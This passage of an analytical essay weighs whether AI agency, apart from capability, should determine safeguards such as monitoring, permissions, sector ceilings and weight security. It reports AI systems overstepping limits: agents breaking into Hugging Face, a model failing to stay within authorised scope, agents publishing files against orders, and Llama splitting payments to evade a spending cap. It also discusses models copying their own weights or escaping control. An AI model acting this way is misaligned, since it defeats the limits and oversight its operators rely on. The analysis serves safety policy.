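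An earlier version of the policy relied more on capability, requiring an argument about the risks of misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. When it is this hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a developer benefits from having another reason to examine the model's behaviour.

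The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately, and also leaves developers to combine the components of agency themselves.

### Decisions in 2026 that turned on behaviour

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI changed how it trains and monitors models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. As models gain wider access, OpenAI relies less on isolating them and more on their alignment and other controls. At each stage, it asks whether the protections together are enough for the model's "capabilities and access".

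OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It does not promise the same for all deployments without tools, so a model's agency can determine whether its deployment is monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If a developer spends $100 million on running models internally, and half of that goes to models with tools, monitoring every model would cost $20 million. Monitoring only the models with tools would save $10 million, provided that the others are safe without monitoring.

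In a more striking case, OpenAI released one version of Astra with extra safeguards after finding a dangerous capability, but shelved the next version because of a behavioural problem. AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the rollout began two days after OpenAI announced that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The newer model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

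The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of agency. In its November post, OpenAI explained the decision only by saying that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If GPT-6.1 is also more capable, the same lapse could do more damage, so capability may have contributed to the decision. The tests revealed a propensity to exceed limits, which is one part of an agency-based account but not an overall measure of agency.

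Some of the incidents OpenAI has disclosed involved no advanced skill. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a model that could not find the public data it was supposed to cite, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite that. In another case, OpenAI had told a group of agents to use only local files. When they had trouble sharing the files, one agent put them on the public internet and sent the others a link. Anyone can upload a file, so a threshold for dangerous capabilities would not have led OpenAI to expect either incident. Training without internet access would have blocked both, whatever the models were inclined to do.

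OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Chan and colleagues think this kind of training plausibly makes language models more agentic, so the rule would direct attention to the stage at which agency may grow. Capability still matters, since the rule covers only frontier models. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards.

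A different measure addresses vague instructions. In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public guidelines for how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version requires models to work out what users, developers and OpenAI intend instead of just following instructions literally. A model that the shop has told to settle complaints fairly needs this guidance constantly, while a fixed refund script does not need it because its designers have specified every step. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the revised guidelines.

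Anthropic's usage policy similarly requires different oversight for recommendations and autonomous actions. Under the version in force since 12 November 2026, customers who use Claude for high-risk purposes in health, law or finance need a person with the authority to review and change its recommendations, as Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* explains. For agents that control hardware, a qualified person has to watch the agent's autonomous actions and be able to stop them. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes the company on its new controls for using Claude to "autonomously take physical actions".

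Whether the first of these rules applies depends on the domain, even if Claude only gives advice. The hardware rule depends on how direct the impact is, and it calls for a different kind of supervision. An editor can correct a recommendation before anyone acts on it, but someone watching a robot arm needs a way to stop it. Here, knowing that a system acts by itself changes what its supervisor must be able to do.

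### Can each safeguard answer to a single factor?

A critic can accept all of these examples and still object that none requires the concept of agency. If a model has too much access, the shop should narrow its permissions. If payments are irreversible, it can hold them for a day. If the instructions are vague, it can list the prohibited actions, and if the model tends to break rules, it can monitor or retrain it. Each safeguard addresses one factor, so a manager who knows all the factors gains nothing by combining them into a degree of agency.

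*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee, presents a similar framework. It uses "capability" to mean an action that a system can carry out by itself with the tools it has, which covers much of what an agency-based account would call affordances. One such capability is "business transactions", which includes making payments. The refund model has this capability when it pays customers itself, but not when it only drafts replies for the clerk. The framework therefore distinguishes the two arrangements in the shop without rating agency.

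An organisation using the framework looks up the risks that come with each capability, with the parts of the agent and with the design of the system. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, drops those below its chosen cut-offs, and applies specific controls to the rest. Khoo and colleagues work through two invented systems:

| | Research assistant | App builder |
|---|---|---|
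| Capabilities | 3, including web search | 7, including running code and managing files |
| Risks to assess | 38 | 48 |
| Risks above the cut-offs | 10 | 25 |

The app builder gets more controls partly because it can do more and partly because its imaginary owner is more cautious and set a lower cut-off for likelihood. The risk that it deletes database tables scores 3 for impact, because the app never leaves a test environment, and 4 for likelihood, because an agent from the coding company Replit had already done something similar. These scores lead to particular controls, which a total score for agency could not do. Khoo and colleagues have not yet tested whether following the framework reduces harm.

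Several of the framework's capabilities already include components of agency, although it avoids the word. It defines "official communication" as publishing on an organisation's behalf without human oversight, which is directness of impact. "Planning and goal management" means turning broad instructions into detailed plans, which combines underspecification with planning.

Factors can also interact in ways that defeat a safeguard designed for one of them. Suppose the shop limits the refund model to $100 per payment, and a customer wrongly demands $450. A model trying to settle the complaint could send four payments of $100 and one of $50. Each payment is within its permissions, and a clerk who sees them separately may approve them all. In Yu, Carroll and Bentley's simulated bank, Llama got around a $1,000 limit in this way even though its instructions explicitly forbade doing so. The shop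 needs a limit on the total refunded to each customer, or a monitor that examines a series of actions together.

A manager who asked whether the model pursues a goal over several steps would probably think of this, while one who asked only about permissions might not. The critic can reply that banks already look for customers who split payments to avoid a reporting limit, so a competent security engineer needs no theory of AI agency. But banks look for this because their customers have goals and can plan, and the engineer would be applying the same idea to software.

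Khoo and colleagues list risks from the interaction of two or more capabilities among those that may remain after an organisation has applied all the controls, but they give no method for finding these interactions. An organisation considering seven capabilities has 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, so it can't examine every combination in depth. Asking how the system might pursue its goal is one way to decide which combinations to examine first.

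Agency may also be more useful for choosing which systems to examine than for choosing safeguards. Khoo and colleagues think organisations cannot keep doing detailed, customised assessments of every agentic system. A company with hundreds of AI applications could first examine those that act without approval, work from broad goals and run for a long time, then use a detailed framework to select the controls. A rough ranking by agency is good enough for deciding which systems to examine first, as long as the company also has a way to identify dangerous systems with little agency.

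Another weakness of fixed permissions is that an agent's behaviour can change after it has been approved. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, recommend that organisations treat authorisation as revocable, depending on how the agent behaves and the conditions it works in. They argue that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do when it chooses its own steps. The shop could let its model pay refunds of up to $20, raise the limit after a month without problems, and lower it again if wrong payments increase. The shop would have less reason to keep reviewing the limit for a script that always applies the same rule, unless the complaints changed.

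### A ceiling on agency in critical sectors

Chan and colleagues briefly suggest a much blunter safeguard. Society might agree on a threshold of agency and forbid any system above it in consequential sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. They do not say where the threshold should be. They also mention limits on computing power, which could slow the growth of agency, and a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve algorithms before anyone uses them.

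The best argument for a blunt rule is that the people who deploy a system often don't bear the harm it causes. Suppose the losses from wrong refunds fall entirely on other people, so no shop has a financial reason to hire a clerk. A mistake does $200 of damage in half the shops and $40 in the other half, but the regulator can't tell which are which. With no rule, the average loss per 10,000 refunds is $12,000. Requiring every shop to hire a clerk lowers the average cost, including the clerk's pay, to $6,200. A perfectly informed regulator would require clerks only in the shops where a mistake does $200 of damage, and the average would be $5,500. The blunt rule achieves most of the possible gain, even though it wastes money in the other half of the shops.

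But that rule is about human approval, which a regulator can check. A threshold of agency would need a single scale, and whether Waymo's car or Claude ranks higher on it depends on how much weight each aspect of agency gets. Khoo and colleagues raise a similar objection to a proposal to add controls as AI systems cross thresholds of decision authority, process autonomy and accountability. They find it appealing in theory but think organisations would struggle to measure these dimensions and set the thresholds.

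It is also unclear whether the ceiling would apply to what a system can do or to what its operator lets it do. ExxonMobil's data agent works in the energy sector and can pursue an open-ended goal, but a supervisor has to approve its consequential actions. A ceiling on technical ability might ban this agent, while a ceiling on permitted autonomy might allow it and ban a weaker system that nobody supervises. The ceiling on permitted autonomy better fits Chan and colleagues' emphasis on directness of impact, and Zheng and colleagues' procedure shows how an organisation could apply it.

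Either version would not restrict harmful systems with little agency, such as programs that predict who will commit a crime. Chan and colleagues themselves point out that researchers have campaigned to ban deep learning for this purpose. Either version might also force a hospital to give up an agent that rearranges meeting rooms without supervision.

OpenAI has proposed limits based on capability instead. In late 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting how far superintelligent systems may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed a set limit. To set the limits, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and other evaluations. The refund model would get the same perplexity score with or without the clerk.

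A limit based on perplexity also has measurement problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. Its strongest feature is the condition for crossing the first limit, which would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, and it argues that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand. If so, regulators have a reason to act on capability before anyone gives the model much autonomy.

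A ceiling would work better if it named the component of agency that matters in each sector. A regulator could forbid irreversible actions without human approval in power stations, or limit how much an agent can trade in a day. Mitchell and colleagues are similarly specific when they argue against full autonomy, because they single out agents that write and run their own code. Rules like these follow from thinking about agency, but an inspector could enforce them without measuring how much agency a system has.

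### Where agency makes no difference

Some safeguards should be the same however much agency a deployment allows. The clearest case is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A thief who copies the refund model's weights can give the model new instructions, connect it to new tools and run it without the clerk. A security team can't use the model's limited role in the shop to predict what a thief will do with it, so the team has to plan for the worst use that the model's capabilities allow.

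Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons follow this logic. They call for stronger protection of a model's weights as it becomes more useful to weapon-makers, whether it works as an agent or only answers questions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. The company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

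Filters against weapons advice are another example, because they would still be necessary if the model had no tools. Developers need to know how much the model's answers would help, which is a question about capability.

Agency matters to weight security if the model itself might steal its weights. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, including its AI systems. A chatbot with no tools has no direct way to copy its own weights, though it might persuade someone to do it. An agent with access to the company's servers might copy them without help, and the precautions against that depend on what the agent can access and how readily it goes beyond its instructions.
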